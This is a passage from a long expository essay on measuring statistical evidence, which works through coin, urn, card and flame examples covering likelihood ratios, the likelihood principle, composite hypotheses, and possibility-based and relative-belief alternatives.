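| Ten heads, for "double-headed" over "fair" | 1,024 | 10 | 30.1 |

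Decibans can also measure the weight of evidence in court. If one person in a million would match a DNA sample by chance, a match carries 60 decibans against a suspect. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) recommends an augmented ratio that also allows for factors such as the suspect's motive and alibi and the chance of a laboratory error. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, that error alone cuts the weight to 30 decibans.

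### When the observations are not independent

Multiplying the separate ratios can give a very inaccurate result when one observation affects the probability of another. Suppose the man who tested positive for a disease takes the same test again and gets another positive result. If the two results were independent, the combined ratio would be 47.5 × 47.5, or about 2,256. A prior of one in a thousand would become a posterior of 0.69, so he would probably have the disease.

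But perhaps most false positives come from a harmless antibody that stays in the blood. Suppose a healthy person who has tested positive once has a 75% chance of testing positive again, while a sick person's chance is still 95%. The second result then has a ratio of only 0.95/0.75, or 1.27. Both results together have a ratio of about 60, so the second test raises the posterior only from 0.045 to 0.057.

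*The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives a rule for combining observations, whether or not they are independent. The weight of O₁ and O₂ together is the weight of O₁ plus the weight of O₂ once O₁ is known. If O₂ merely repeats O₁, it adds no weight. Good applies this to criminal trials. Jurors should not base their prior odds of guilt on the fact that the defendant is in the dock, because the reasons he is there overlap with the evidence they will hear, and they would be counting it twice.

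Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger than the separate ratios suggest. Suppose two coins are either ordinary or linked so that they always land the same way up, with heads and tails equally probable. Each coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads under both hypotheses, so each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the probability that both land heads is 1/2 if they are linked and 1/4 if they are not, so two heads favour "linked" by 2 to 1. Ten matching pairs favour it by 1,024 to 1, while multiplying the ratios for the 20 separate results gives a ratio of 1.

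## How a likelihood function differs from a probability distribution over hypotheses

A likelihood function describes how an observation changes a person's confidence in each hypothesis, and a probability distribution over the hypotheses describes the confidence itself. Both give each hypothesis a number, so they can look alike. After a coin lands heads ten times, the likelihoods are 1 for a double-headed coin and 1/1,024 for a fair one, which look much like the beliefs of someone almost sure that the coin is double-headed.

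### When two observations lead to the same posterior

In Royall's trial, we can take the observation to be the exact sequence of results or only the number of successes. Under every hypothesis, the observed number of successes is 24,310 times as probable as the exact sequence, so both observations lead to the same posterior from any given prior. By a general theorem, two observations O₁ and O₂ lead to the same posterior from every prior if and only if their likelihood functions are proportional, meaning that some number k satisfies P(O₁|a) = k × P(O₂|a) for every hypothesis a.

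The proof assumes finitely many simple hypotheses, with O₁ and O₂ each possible under at least one of them. Steel (2007) gives a short proof of one direction in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*. If each likelihood for O₁ is k times the corresponding likelihood for O₂, then k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator in Bayes' theorem and cancels, leaving the posterior after O₂.

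Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, also prove the converse, that if O₁ and O₂ lead to the same posterior from every prior, their likelihood functions are proportional. The two observations must rule out the same hypotheses. If O₁ ruled out a and O₂ did not, we could split the prior evenly between a and some hypothesis that O₁ allows, and a would have a posterior of 0 after O₁ but not after O₂. For any two hypotheses a and b that both observations allow, starting from even odds, the posterior odds of a against b are P(O₁|a)/P(O₁|b) after O₁ and P(O₂|a)/P(O₂|b) after O₂. These are equal, so P(O₁|a)/P(O₂|a) equals P(O₁|b)/P(O₂|b). This holds for every such pair, so the ratio is the same number, k, for every hypothesis that both observations allow.

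If O₁ and O₂ lead to the same posterior from one prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability, their likelihood functions are proportional. O₁ and O₂ therefore lead to the same posterior from every other prior.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf illustrate proportional likelihoods with an urn of one of two types, each containing 100 balls.

| | Blue | White | Cyan | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
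| Type 1 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Type 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

A blue ball is half as probable as a white one for either type of urn, but both colours favour type 1 by 3 to 2, so the rarer colour isn't stronger evidence. Drawing a blue ball has the same probability as drawing a white ball and then getting heads on a fair coin, which is 0.15 for type 1 and 0.10 for type 2. Since the coin has nothing to do with the urn, getting heads as well as a white ball can't be better evidence than the white ball alone.

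Mayo-Wilson and Saraf replace the coin with a second draw because they want a version of this argument that works without numbers. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier had good evidence against the phlogiston theory of combustion, but no statistics. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that people who can judge only which of two outcomes is more probable can still agree on which hypothesis an observation favours, and in some cases on whether two observations are equivalent. However, their framework has no obvious counterpart to the idea that a ratio measures the strength of evidence, because that idea requires numerical likelihoods.

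The theorem is about posteriors, and Steel points out that a conclusion about evidence requires the further premise that two observations support a hypothesis equally if they lead to the same posterior for it. Adding this premise gives the likelihood principle, under which observations with proportional likelihood functions are equivalent evidence.

Some proposed measures of support violate the premise, obvious as it sounds. One of them subtracts P(a|not O) from P(a|O). If the two types of urn are equally probable at first, the probability of type 1 rises to 0.6 after either a blue or a white ball. It falls to 0.486 after a non-blue ball and to 0.467 after a non-white ball. On this measure the white ball gives type 1 more support (0.133) than the blue one (0.114), although anyone would have the same beliefs after seeing either. Steel argues for the premise from decision theory. A person who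 chooses whatever has the highest expected utility would act the same way after either ball.

### Halpern and Pucella's weight of evidence

Multiplying a likelihood function by a constant leaves every posterior unchanged, while any other change to the function alters some posterior. We can therefore treat the function, up to a constant factor, as a rule for turning priors into posteriors by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin suggested in 1992 that evidence is such a rule, and Halpern and Pucella adopt this view.

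The rule also works backwards, since dividing each hypothesis's posterior probability by its prior gives the likelihood function up to a constant factor. If someone knows a coin is either fair or double-headed, and her probability that it is double-headed rises from 0.1 to 0.5, her odds have risen from 1:9 to 1:1. Whatever she observed must therefore have been nine times as probable with a double-headed coin as with a fair one.

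Halpern and Pucella pick out one of the many proportional versions of the function by dividing each likelihood by the sum of them all:

w(O,a) = P(O|a) / [the sum of P(O|b) over every hypothesis b, including a].

They call w(O,a) the weight that O lends to a. Good's weight of evidence is a different quantity, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. After one head, the weight is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 for "double-headed" and 1/3 for "fair". After ten heads, the weights are 1,024/1,025 and 1/1,025. The weight of a is 0 if O rules out a, and 1 if O rules out everything except a.

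Someone who acquires a prior can multiply it by the weights instead of the likelihoods, then rescale the products to sum to 1. If a has a prior of 2/3 and a weight of 3/4, and b is the only alternative, the products are 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for a and 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for b, so the posterior of a is 6/7. (The paper's formula misprints the prior as 1/2.) Halpern and Pucella show that this always agrees with Bayes' theorem, because the weights are proportional to the likelihoods. We can also combine independent observations by multiplying their weights and rescaling. If one head gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, two heads give products of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5.

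The weights always add up to 1, but Halpern and Pucella warn against interpreting them as probabilities. The two are easy to confuse because each weight equals the posterior probability of someone who started with equal priors. After one head, someone who initially thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or double-headed should assign a probability of 2/3 to "double-headed", while someone who started with different priors should assign a different probability.

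### Splitting the fair coin in two

Suppose the mint puts either a lion or a ship on the tails side of its fair coins, and someone replaces "fair" on her list of hypotheses with "fair with a lion" and "fair with a ship". Each gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one head the likelihoods are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so dividing by the sum gives "double-headed" a weight of 1/2 instead of 2/3. The head is still twice as probable under "double-headed" as under either fair hypothesis.

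| Hypotheses on the list | Weight of "double-headed" after one head | Likelihood ratio of "double-headed" to each fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Double-headed, fair | 0.667 | 2 |
| Double-headed, fair with a lion, fair with a ship | 0.5 | 2 |
| Double-headed, fair with one of fifty designs | 0.038 | 2 |
| Double-headed, fair, lands heads three-quarters of the time | 0.444 | 2 |

The weight depends on the list of hypotheses for the same reason that the principle of indifference does. Using the weight as a posterior assumes equal priors, and splitting the fair coin into two hypotheses raises its share of the prior from 1/2 to 2/3. A person with a real prior avoids the problem by splitting the prior along with the hypothesis. If she gave "fair" a prior of 1/2, she now gives each of the two fair designs 1/4. The products of prior and likelihood are 1/2 for "double-headed" and 1/8 for each fair design,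 so the posterior of "double-headed" is still 2/3.

Dividing by the largest likelihood instead of the sum, as in the relative likelihoods for Royall's trial, avoids this effect. "Double-headed" then gets 1 and every fair coin gets 1/2, however many designs there are. Halpern and Pucella attribute a version of this measure to the statistician Glenn Shafer, but prefer to divide by the sum because they find the results more intuitive when several observations are combined. The choice doesn't matter for comparing single hypotheses, because both versions preserve the ratios between likelihoods.

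### What adds up to 1

For a single toss, we can set out the probabilities with the hypotheses in rows and the outcomes in columns.

| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Double-headed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3/2 | 1/2 | |

In a table with one row per hypothesis and one column per outcome, each row is a probability distribution over the outcomes, so it adds up to 1. A likelihood function is a column, and its entries come from different distributions, so their total can be larger or smaller than 1.

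The probabilities that each hypothesis gives to the possible outcomes must add up to 1, and this limits what an experiment can show. Halpern and Pucella give an example with three hypotheses (a, b and c) and an experiment with two outcomes. One outcome is meant to give the hypotheses weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the other 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each set of weights looks reasonable alone, but no experiment could produce both. The first outcome would have to be equally probable under a and b, and the second twice as probable under b, so the probabilities for b would have a higher total than those for a. In general, if one possible outcome favours b over a, another must favour a over b, just as heads can favour the double-headed coin only because tails would count against it.

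Likelihoods also don't add the way probabilities do. If a and b cannot both be true, the probability of "a or b" is the sum of their probabilities. But after one head, the likelihoods of a fair coin and a double-headed coin are 1/2 and 1, and their sum, 3/2, is too large to be a probability. The probability of heads given that the coin is either fair or double-headed is an average of 1/2 and 1, weighted by the prior. The statistician Allan Birnbaum, whose definitions *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) reprints, wrote in 1969 that the likelihood concept includes no specific notion of evidence supporting a set of hypotheses.

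For a continuous range of hypotheses, the area under the likelihood function replaces the sum, and it doesn't have to be 1 either. The area also depends on how we label the hypotheses. After one success, it is 1/2 if we label the success rates by t and 2/3 if we label them by t², although each rate has the same likelihood under both labels. So the area under part of a likelihood curve isn't the probability that the true rate lies in that range.

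### Gaining on a rival while becoming less probable

Probabilities can grade a single hypothesis, but likelihoods can only compare hypotheses. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* gives the example of a piece of white metal that burns with a bluish-white flame. The flame favours cerium, which burns blue, over cadmium, which burns red. But tin burns bluish-white, so the flame doesn't seem to be good evidence for cerium.

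Suppose the metal is cerium, cadmium or tin, with a prior probability of 1/3 each. An observer who sometimes misjudges colours reports a bluish-white flame with probability 1/4 if the metal is cerium, 1/8 if cadmium and 1/2 if tin. The overall probability of her report is the average of these three values, 7/24 or about 0.292.

| Metal | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior | Posterior divided by prior |
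|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.86 |
| Cadmium | 1/8 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
| Tin | 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.571 | 1.71 |

The report doubles the odds of cerium against cadmium, from 1:1 to 2:1. But it lowers the probability of cerium from 0.333 to 0.286, because it raises the probability of tin so much. For someone who already knew that the metal wasn't tin, the same report would raise the probability of cerium from 0.5 to 0.667.

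By Bayes' theorem, the posterior of a hypothesis a divided by its prior is P(O|a)/P(O), so the probability of a rises exactly when its likelihood is above P(O), the average of the likelihoods weighted by their priors. The likelihood of cerium is 0.25. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, the average is 0.292, so the probability of cerium falls. If tin had a prior of only 0.1 and the other two had 0.45 each, the average would be about 0.219, and the probability of cerium would rise from 0.45 to 0.514. When cerium and cadmium have equal priors, the probability of cerium rises if the prior of tin is below 1/5 and falls if it is above 1/5.

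A person without a prior can still draw some conclusions about single hypotheses, because the average likelihood can't be above the highest likelihood or below the lowest. Suppose tin, cerium and cadmium are the only possibilities and none of them has a prior of 0. Tin has the highest likelihood and cadmium the lowest, so the report must make tin more probable and cadmium less probable, whatever the priors are. Cerium's likelihood is between theirs, so the report could make it more or less probable.

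### Evidence as an increase in probability

Many philosophers define evidence by this change in probability, so that O is evidence for a if P(a|O) is higher than P(a) and evidence against a if it is lower. Steel calls this incremental confirmation, as opposed to absolute confirmation, which requires the posterior to reach some threshold. Under this definition, the bluish-white flame is evidence against cerium if the priors are equal, and evidence for it if tin has a prior of 0.1. Under the law of likelihood, the flame favours cerium over cadmium by 2 to 1 in both cases, but it is not evidence for or against cerium alone.

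Royall called the rival definition the law of changing probability. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* quotes his objection that it is "of limited usefulness in scientific discourse" because it depends on a prior that is usually unknown or personal.

The two definitions are closer than they seem in this dispute. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that, for simple hypotheses a and b that can't both be true, O favours a over b under the law of likelihood exactly when it would raise the probability of a for everyone who knew that one of them was true and gave both some probability. So if a and b are the only possibilities, the definitions agree about which of them O supports. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also prove that one observation has a higher likelihood ratio for a over b than another exactly when it would leave all these people more confident in a than the other would. They suggest that the ratio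 may seem a plausible measure of evidence only because of this agreement.

Michael Evans has built a full method of statistical inference on the increase in probability. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, measure evidence by the relative belief ratio, the posterior divided by the prior, as in the last column of the table of metals. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. They measure the strength of the evidence separately, in the simplest case by the posterior. If the ratio is above 1 and the posterior is high, the evidence for the hypothesis is strong.

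Evans and Zheng object to Royall's approach mainly because relative likelihoods have no natural cut-off between evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it. They also do not accept his comparison with draws from an urn as a gold standard for every other problem. The relative belief ratio has a clear cut-off at 1, which the prior supplies. The ratio equals P(O|a)/P(O), so it is the likelihood function multiplied by 1/P(O). A likelihoodist could multiply by any other constant, but Evans and Zheng cannot, because 1 would then no longer be the cut-off.

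The relative belief ratio can change with the prior. In Royall's trial, a success rate of 0.8 gives the nine successes and eight failures a probability of 0.344 millionths. With a flat prior over all the rates, the average probability is 2.29 millionths. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio of 0.15, which is evidence against 0.8. If the researchers think the rate must be 0.2 or 0.8, with equal priors, the average is 0.215 millionths and the ratio is 1.6, which is evidence for 0.8. Evans and Zheng reply that the choice of a statistical model is subjective too, and that statisticians can check a prior against the data and replace it if the two conflict.

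Evans and Zheng also argue that the scale of relative likelihoods is misleading. One of their examples amounts to comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 999 times in 1,000. A tail favours the fair coin by 500 to 1, but a head favours the biased coin by only about 2 to 1. With equal priors, the favoured coin has a posterior probability of 0.998 after a tail and 0.67 after a head, and they conclude that the likelihoods exaggerate the contrast. This isn't convincing, because those posteriors are equivalent to odds of 500 to 1 and 2 to 1, and the contrast looks smaller only because probabilities cannot go above 1.

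They also show that, for any prior, the hypotheses that O supports are those with a likelihood above P(O). This cut-off depends on the prior, but the order of the hypotheses by likelihood doesn't. So even without a prior, a range of values meant to contain the hypotheses that O supports shouldn't leave out any value with a higher likelihood than one it includes.

Some standard methods break this rule. Particle physicists often use intervals that Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins designed for quantities that can't be negative. If a measurement of such a quantity is 1.70 with a standard error of 1, their 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 3.66. It includes 3.6 but not 0.05, although 0.05 is closer to the measurement and has a likelihood about 1.6 times as high. Feldman and Cousins wanted their 95% intervals to contain the true value in at least 95% of experiments. Evans and Zheng accept that this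 guarantee matters for reliability but deny that such intervals represent the evidence.

### Fitelson's objection

The philosopher Branden Fitelson has argued that the law of likelihood goes wrong when hypotheses overlap. Someone draws a card at random from an ordinary deck, and it is a spade. The ace of spades is certain to be a spade, while a black card has only a 1/2 chance of being one, so the law of likelihood implies that the spade favours "ace of spades" over "black" by 2 to 1. But this seems absurd, because drawing a spade proves that the card is black, and the card is probably not the ace.

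Defining evidence as an increase in probability leaves open how to measure the increase. Steel discusses three common measures: the posterior minus the prior, the posterior divided by the prior, and the likelihood ratio of the hypothesis to its denial.

| | Ace of spades | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| Posterior after a spade | 0.077 | 1 |
| Posterior minus prior | 0.058 | 0.5 |
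| Posterior divided by prior | 4 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio to its own denial | 4.25 | infinite |

Subtraction and the comparison with the denial both give "black" more support, as Fitelson's intuition requires. Division gives "ace of spades" more support, so anyone who uses relative belief ratios to compare these hypotheses faces the same objection as a likelihoodist. Of the three measures, only division satisfies the principle that equal likelihoods mean equal support. Steel thinks that Bayesians have no compelling reason to accept or reject this principle, and that no single measure is best for every purpose.

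One response is to weaken the law so that it covers only cases where a makes O more probable than b does and the denial of a makes O less probable than the denial of b does. This excludes the card example, because a card has a 12/51 chance of being a spade if it isn't the ace of spades and no chance if it isn't black. But someone without a prior usually can't apply the weaker law, since the denial of a hypothesis often covers many other hypotheses and has no definite likelihood. The weaker law also isn't neutral between measures of support, since Festa and Cevolani, in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, construct a measure of the increase in probability that violates it.

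The more common reply is that the law applies only to rivals, meaning hypotheses that can't both be true. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* builds this into its definition of favouring. The rival to "ace of spades" is then "some other black card", and 12 of the 25 other black cards are spades. Learning that the card is a spade therefore favours the ace by 25 to 12, or about 2.1 to 1. This is much less strange, because the odds of the ace against the other black cards rise only from 1:25 to 1:12, so "some other black card" is still far more probable.

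The restriction makes sense because, when two hypotheses are rivals and one of them must be true, any gain in probability for one is a loss for the other, so we can ask which of them an observation favours. But "the card is the ace of spades" and "the card is black" can both be true, and learning that the card is a spade makes both more probable.

The restriction causes a problem because scientists often want to compare overlapping hypotheses. For example, they might ask whether data fit a straight line or a quadratic curve, even though a straight line is a quadratic curve with no bend. A likelihoodist can make the two mutually exclusive by comparing straight lines with curves that do bend. But each group still covers infinitely many simple hypotheses, so neither assigns the data a single probability.

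## Hypotheses that give the observation no single probability

"The coin is biased" is a composite hypothesis, so it gives ten heads no single probability. It has no likelihood until someone adds how probable each kind of biased coin is, assuming the coin is biased. If a composite hypothesis H consists of the simple hypotheses a and c, then

P(O|H) = P(O|a) × P(a|H) + P(O|c) × P(c|H).

The weights P(a|H) and P(c|H) add up to 1, so the likelihood of H is between the likelihoods of a and c. Sometimes the set-up fixes the weights, for example if someone chose between a and c by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise the weights are priors, and a person who has no priors usually can't supply them. Weights are even harder to supply for "none of these", because nobody can list its components.

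### Five draws from Royall's urn

Royall used an urn of black and white balls to show how much depends on the weights. Someone draws five balls with replacement, and none is white. The composite hypothesis H is that either a quarter or three-quarters of the balls are white, and its rival is that half are white.

Five black balls have a probability of 243/1,024 if a quarter of the balls are white, 32/1,024 if half are and 1/1,024 if three-quarters are. So the draws favour "a quarter" over "half" by about 7.6 to 1, and "half" over "three-quarters" by 32 to 1. If w is the weight of "a quarter" within H, the likelihood of H is (242w + 1)/1,024. The draws therefore favour H over "half" only if w is above 31/242, or about 0.128, which means that the prior of "a quarter" is more than 31/211 of the prior of "three-quarters".

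Suppose the urn was chosen at random from a box of 100 urns, 50 of which are half white. If 49 of the others are a quarter white and one is three-quarters white, the five draws raise the probability of H from 50% to 88%. If 49 are three-quarters white and one is a quarter white, the same draws lower it to 15%.

| How to treat "a quarter or three-quarters" | Its ratio to "half" after five black balls |
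|---|---|
| Report the components separately | 7.6 and 1/32 |
| Average them with equal weights | 3.8 |
| Average them, with a weight of 0.02 on "a quarter" | 0.18 |
| Take the best component | 7.6 |

### Reporting the components

Royall preferred the first row. He held that the law of likelihood does not apply to composite hypotheses, and that an investigator should report the comparisons between simple ones. According to Chalom and Prado, Edwards dismissed composite hypotheses as uninteresting to science, and Royall considered their exclusion an advantage of his approach.

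We can report the likelihood of each component of H without a prior. Whatever weights the components have, the likelihood ratio of H to "half" must lie between 1/32 and 7.6. If every component had given the draws a higher probability than "half" did, everyone would agree that the draws favoured H.

Investigators often ask about composite hypotheses in which some components make the observation more probable than the rival does and others make it less probable. In Royall's trial, the obvious question is whether the new treatment's success rate is higher than the old one's 20%. But "more than 20%" includes a rate of 90%, which makes the nine successes in 17 about 22 times less probable than a rate of 20% does. Mayo complains on Error Statistics that the law of likelihood can't handle even simple one-sided questions like this, for which ordinary testing theory has optimal tests. Even a comparison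 of two means involves composites if the spread of the measurements is unknown, because each mean could go with any spread. Chalom and Prado note that statisticians usually get round this by using, for each mean, the spread that makes the data most probable given that mean.

### Averaging

Averaging the likelihoods gives the right answer if the weights are right. Bayesians call the ratio of two averaged likelihoods a Bayes factor. But the weights can determine the result, and readers may mistake the result for a fact about the data.

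For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives 60 heads a probability of 0.0108. If "biased" spreads its weight evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1, all 101 possible numbers of heads are equally probable, so 60 heads has a probability of 1/101, or 0.0099. The result then slightly favours "fair". But if the weight is spread evenly only between 0.5 and 0.7, the result favours "biased" by about 4.4 to 1. The wider spread does worse because it puts most of its weight on coins that would hardly ever land heads 60 times in 100 tosses.

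### Taking the best component

The third remedy gives H the likelihood of its best-fitting component. Statisticians have long used the resulting ratio, the generalised likelihood ratio, in significance tests. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, argues that it also measures evidence, and the statistician David Bickel has made a similar proposal.

Zhang starts from two axioms. First, if every component of one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than every component of another, the data support the first hypothesis over the second. Second, if the data support a hypothesis over a rival, they also support anything that the hypothesis implies over that rival. Now suppose that the best component of H has a higher likelihood than every component of its rival. By the first axiom, the data support that component over the rival. The component implies H, so by the second axiom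 the data support H over the rival. The axioms don't determine how strong the support is, and Zhang simply adopts the ratio of the highest likelihoods as the measure.

This gives definite answers to practical questions. In Royall's trial, the data support "more than 20%" over "20% or less" by 91 to 1. Zhang also discusses a trial in which 83 of 88 children with a kidney tumour responded to chemotherapy and 69 of 76 to radiation. The ratio is 138 for the hypothesis that chemotherapy's response rate is at most 10 percentage points lower than radiation's, but only about 1.45 for the hypothesis that it is higher.

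The method also avoids Fitelson's puzzle about the spade. If each card is a simple hypothesis, "black" and "the ace of spades" both contain a card that is certain to be a spade, so observing a spade supports them equally. In general, under this method, no observation can support a hypothesis over anything that the hypothesis implies.

However, taking the best component amounts to putting all the weight on whichever component turned out to fit best. For the urn, this gives a ratio of 7.6 in favour of H, even if the urn came from the box in which H falls from 50% to 15%. Royall had pointed out that the odds of a composite hypothesis can go up or down depending on the prior. Zhang replies that this only highlights how subjective Bayesian analysis is, but here the prior comes from counting the urns in a box, which is not subjective. The second axiom fails in this case because the five black balls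 favour "a quarter" over "half" but count so heavily against "three-quarters" that "a quarter or three-quarters" becomes less probable relative to "half".

Judging a hypothesis by its best component also means that the data can never favour "fair" over "biased". If a coin lands heads exactly 50 times in 100, a chance of heads of 0.5001 fits almost as well as 0.5, and values closer to 0.5 fit better still, so the ratio is 1. Averaging over all possible chances of heads with equal weight instead favours "fair" by 8 to 1. Zhang accepts that data can't usually support a single value over all the others combined.

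Using the best component does not always exaggerate the evidence. In Royall's trial, averaging over flat spreads gives a ratio of "more than 20%" to "20% or less" of about 274, three times the 91 obtained from the best components. The average for "20% or less" includes rates near zero, which pull it well below the likelihood of that hypothesis's best component, 20% itself.

Zhang shows that it is absurd to give a composite hypothesis the likelihood of its worst component, even as a cautious choice. If one possible value has a likelihood of zero, the hypothesis "some value or other" also gets zero, so the evidence would favor any value with a positive likelihood over it by an infinite ratio, even though "some value or other" is certainly true.

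### Likelihood as possibility

Some writers turn the best-component rule into a complete alternative to probability. They call the relative likelihood of a simple hypothesis its possibility. The possibility of a composite hypothesis is the highest possibility among its components, not the sum of those possibilities. The necessity of a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

If the urn must be a quarter, half or three-quarters white, drawing five black balls gives these hypotheses possibilities of 1, 0.132 and 0.004. The hypothesis "a quarter or three-quarters" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.868. *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics* (Patriota, 2015) explains how to read such numbers. A possibility of 1 means that the data contain nothing against the hypothesis, though they may contain nothing against its denial either. A low possibility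 means that every version of the hypothesis fits the data much worse than some alternative does.

In the 1990s, Didier Dubois, Serafín Moral and Henri Prade developed a short argument for using the maximum. An average can't exceed the highest of the values being averaged, so whatever the weights, the likelihood of a composite hypothesis can't exceed the maximum likelihood among its components. If it also can't be lower than the likelihood of any hypothesis that implies it, it must equal that maximum. This second premise is Zhang's second axiom, so anyone who rejects the axiom can reject the argument.

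Giang and Shenoy prove in *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) that likelihoods extended to sets in this way satisfy the rules of possibility theory. *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) explains that the highest likelihood within H is an upper limit, over all priors, on the probability that H is true and O occurs. A posterior would require dividing by P(O), which is unknown without a prior. Dividing by the largest possible value of P(O) gives the relative likelihood. Dempster's rule did the same calculation on the vacuous prior, so the relative likelihood has the same weakness. A possibility of 0.132 for "half" does not limit the posterior probability of "half", which is 85% in the less favourable box.

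Peter Walley and Serafín Moral looked for better rules in 1999. They wanted to get upper and lower probabilities from the likelihood function alone, but required that the rules never lead to a sure loss like that of the prisoner with two tickets.

### Separate observations

Multiplying best-component ratios goes wrong when observations arrive one at a time, as it did with the two sets of ten coin tosses. Suppose the first ball from Royall's urn is white and the second is black. Under H, the white ball is most probable if three-quarters of the balls are white, so its best-component ratio favours H over "half" by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The black ball is most probable if only a quarter are white, so its ratio also favours H by 1.5. The product is 2.25, but it combines two components that cannot both be true of the same urn. The probability of white then black is 3/16 under either component of H and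 4/16 under "half", so the two draws together favour "half" by 4 to 3, whatever the weights on H's components.

Walley made this requirement one of his axioms for turning likelihoods into belief functions, which generalise both probability and possibility. As *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) explains, under this axiom, treating independent observations as one compound observation must give the same result as evaluating them separately and then combining the results.

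Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions combines separate observations by Dempster's rule, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (Monney, 2013) uses the theory to define a ratio for composite hypotheses. Its example is an urn of four balls, with the same three proportions among the possibilities. Suppose the balls are numbered 1 to 4, with the white ones first. If ball 1 is drawn and is white, the urn has at least one white ball. If ball 3 is drawn and is black, the urn has fewer than three white balls. We don't see the numbers, but we can count the pairs of numbers compatible with each hypothesis. For a white ball and then a black one, five of the 16 equally probable pairs are compatible with "one or three white balls" and four with "two white balls". The ratio is therefore 5 to 4 in favour of H.

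Monney also describes a second model, in which chance determines separately for each possible number of white balls what colour would be drawn. This model gives every hypothesis the same likelihoods as the first, but the ratio for H is 1.36. He accepts that the answer depends on the model and regards the mechanism as extra information.

| How to combine a white and a black ball | Ratio of H to "half" |
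|---|---|
| Multiply the best-component ratios | 2.25 |
| Monney's model with independent chances | 1.36 |
| Monney's model with numbered balls | 1.25 |
| Best component for both draws together | 0.75 |
| Average for both draws together, any weights | 0.75 |

Only 0.75 can be right, since everyone with a prior would find that the odds of H had fallen by a quarter. The safe procedure is to keep a separate likelihood for each simple hypothesis, multiply it by the likelihood from each new observation, and take the maximum only at the end. Averaged likelihoods can be combined one observation at a time, but only if the weights are updated after each one.

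### Martin's possibilistic inference

The statistician Ryan Martin accepts possibility as the right form for conclusions without a prior, but he thinks that relative likelihoods need recalibrating first, because the same relative likelihood can be common in one problem and rare in another. For example, the true hypothesis gets a relative likelihood of 0.132 or less about 6% of the time with five draws from an urn in which half the balls are white, about 13% of the time for the number of tanks in Hacking's tank problem, and about 4% of the time for the mean of a single normally distributed measurement.

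Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, therefore replaces the relative likelihood with this frequency. The new possibility of a simple hypothesis a is the probability, if a is true, of an observation that gives a relative likelihood no higher than O does. For "half white", the calculation goes like this:

- After no white balls in five, the relative likelihood of "half" is 0.132.
- Five white balls would also give 0.132, and any other result would give more.
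- If half the balls are white, the probability of no white balls or five is 2/32.

The possibility of "half" is therefore 0.0625. The same method gives 1 for "a quarter" and 0.001 for "three-quarters". A composite hypothesis still takes the highest value among its components, so "a quarter or three-quarters" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.9375.

The advantage is a guarantee that Martin calls validity. The probability that a true hypothesis gets a possibility of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05, and the same holds for any other threshold between 0 and 1. Similarly, a false hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of getting a necessity above 0.95. Ordinary significance tests offer a similar guarantee, but Martin emphasizes that his holds for every hypothesis at once, including a composite hypothesis chosen after seeing the data.

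Martin argues that no probability distribution could offer this guarantee. In 2019, Balch and colleagues proved the "false confidence theorem", which applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution. For any frequency short of 100%, there is a false hypothesis that the method will give a high probability at least that often. Some cases are trivial. A continuous distribution gives almost no probability to a tiny interval, so it gives a high probability to the truth lying elsewhere even when it doesn't. Martin's less trivial example is a straight line fitted to 25 points. The true line crosses zero at −3, but it is so nearly flat that the data hardly show where. In simulations, a standard default prior very often led to a high probability that the line crossed zero above −1.

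A Bayesian with a well-founded prior doesn't need to worry about this, because that prior will give low probability to hypotheses that are usually false. The theorem matters more to someone who uses a formal prior and then treats the posterior as a description of the world.

Martin's guarantee also has limits. Suppose the urn came from the box with 50 half-white urns, 49 that are three-quarters white and one that is a quarter white. Five black balls still give "half" a possibility of only 0.0625, although 85% of the urns that produce this result are half white. This doesn't violate validity, because half-white urns rarely produce five balls of one colour. Validity limits how often the method goes wrong over all possible results, but not how often it goes wrong when all five balls are black. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*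 (Martin, 2023) extends the method to people with some prior information, such as a range of priors, so that they can use that information.

The possibility also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If the proportion of white balls could be anything from 0 to 1, the possibility of "a quarter or three-quarters" falls from 1 to about 0.25, because "no white balls" is then on the list and fits better. Martin's numbers depend on more than the likelihood function, since the 0.0625 for "half" includes the probability of drawing five white balls, which did not happen.

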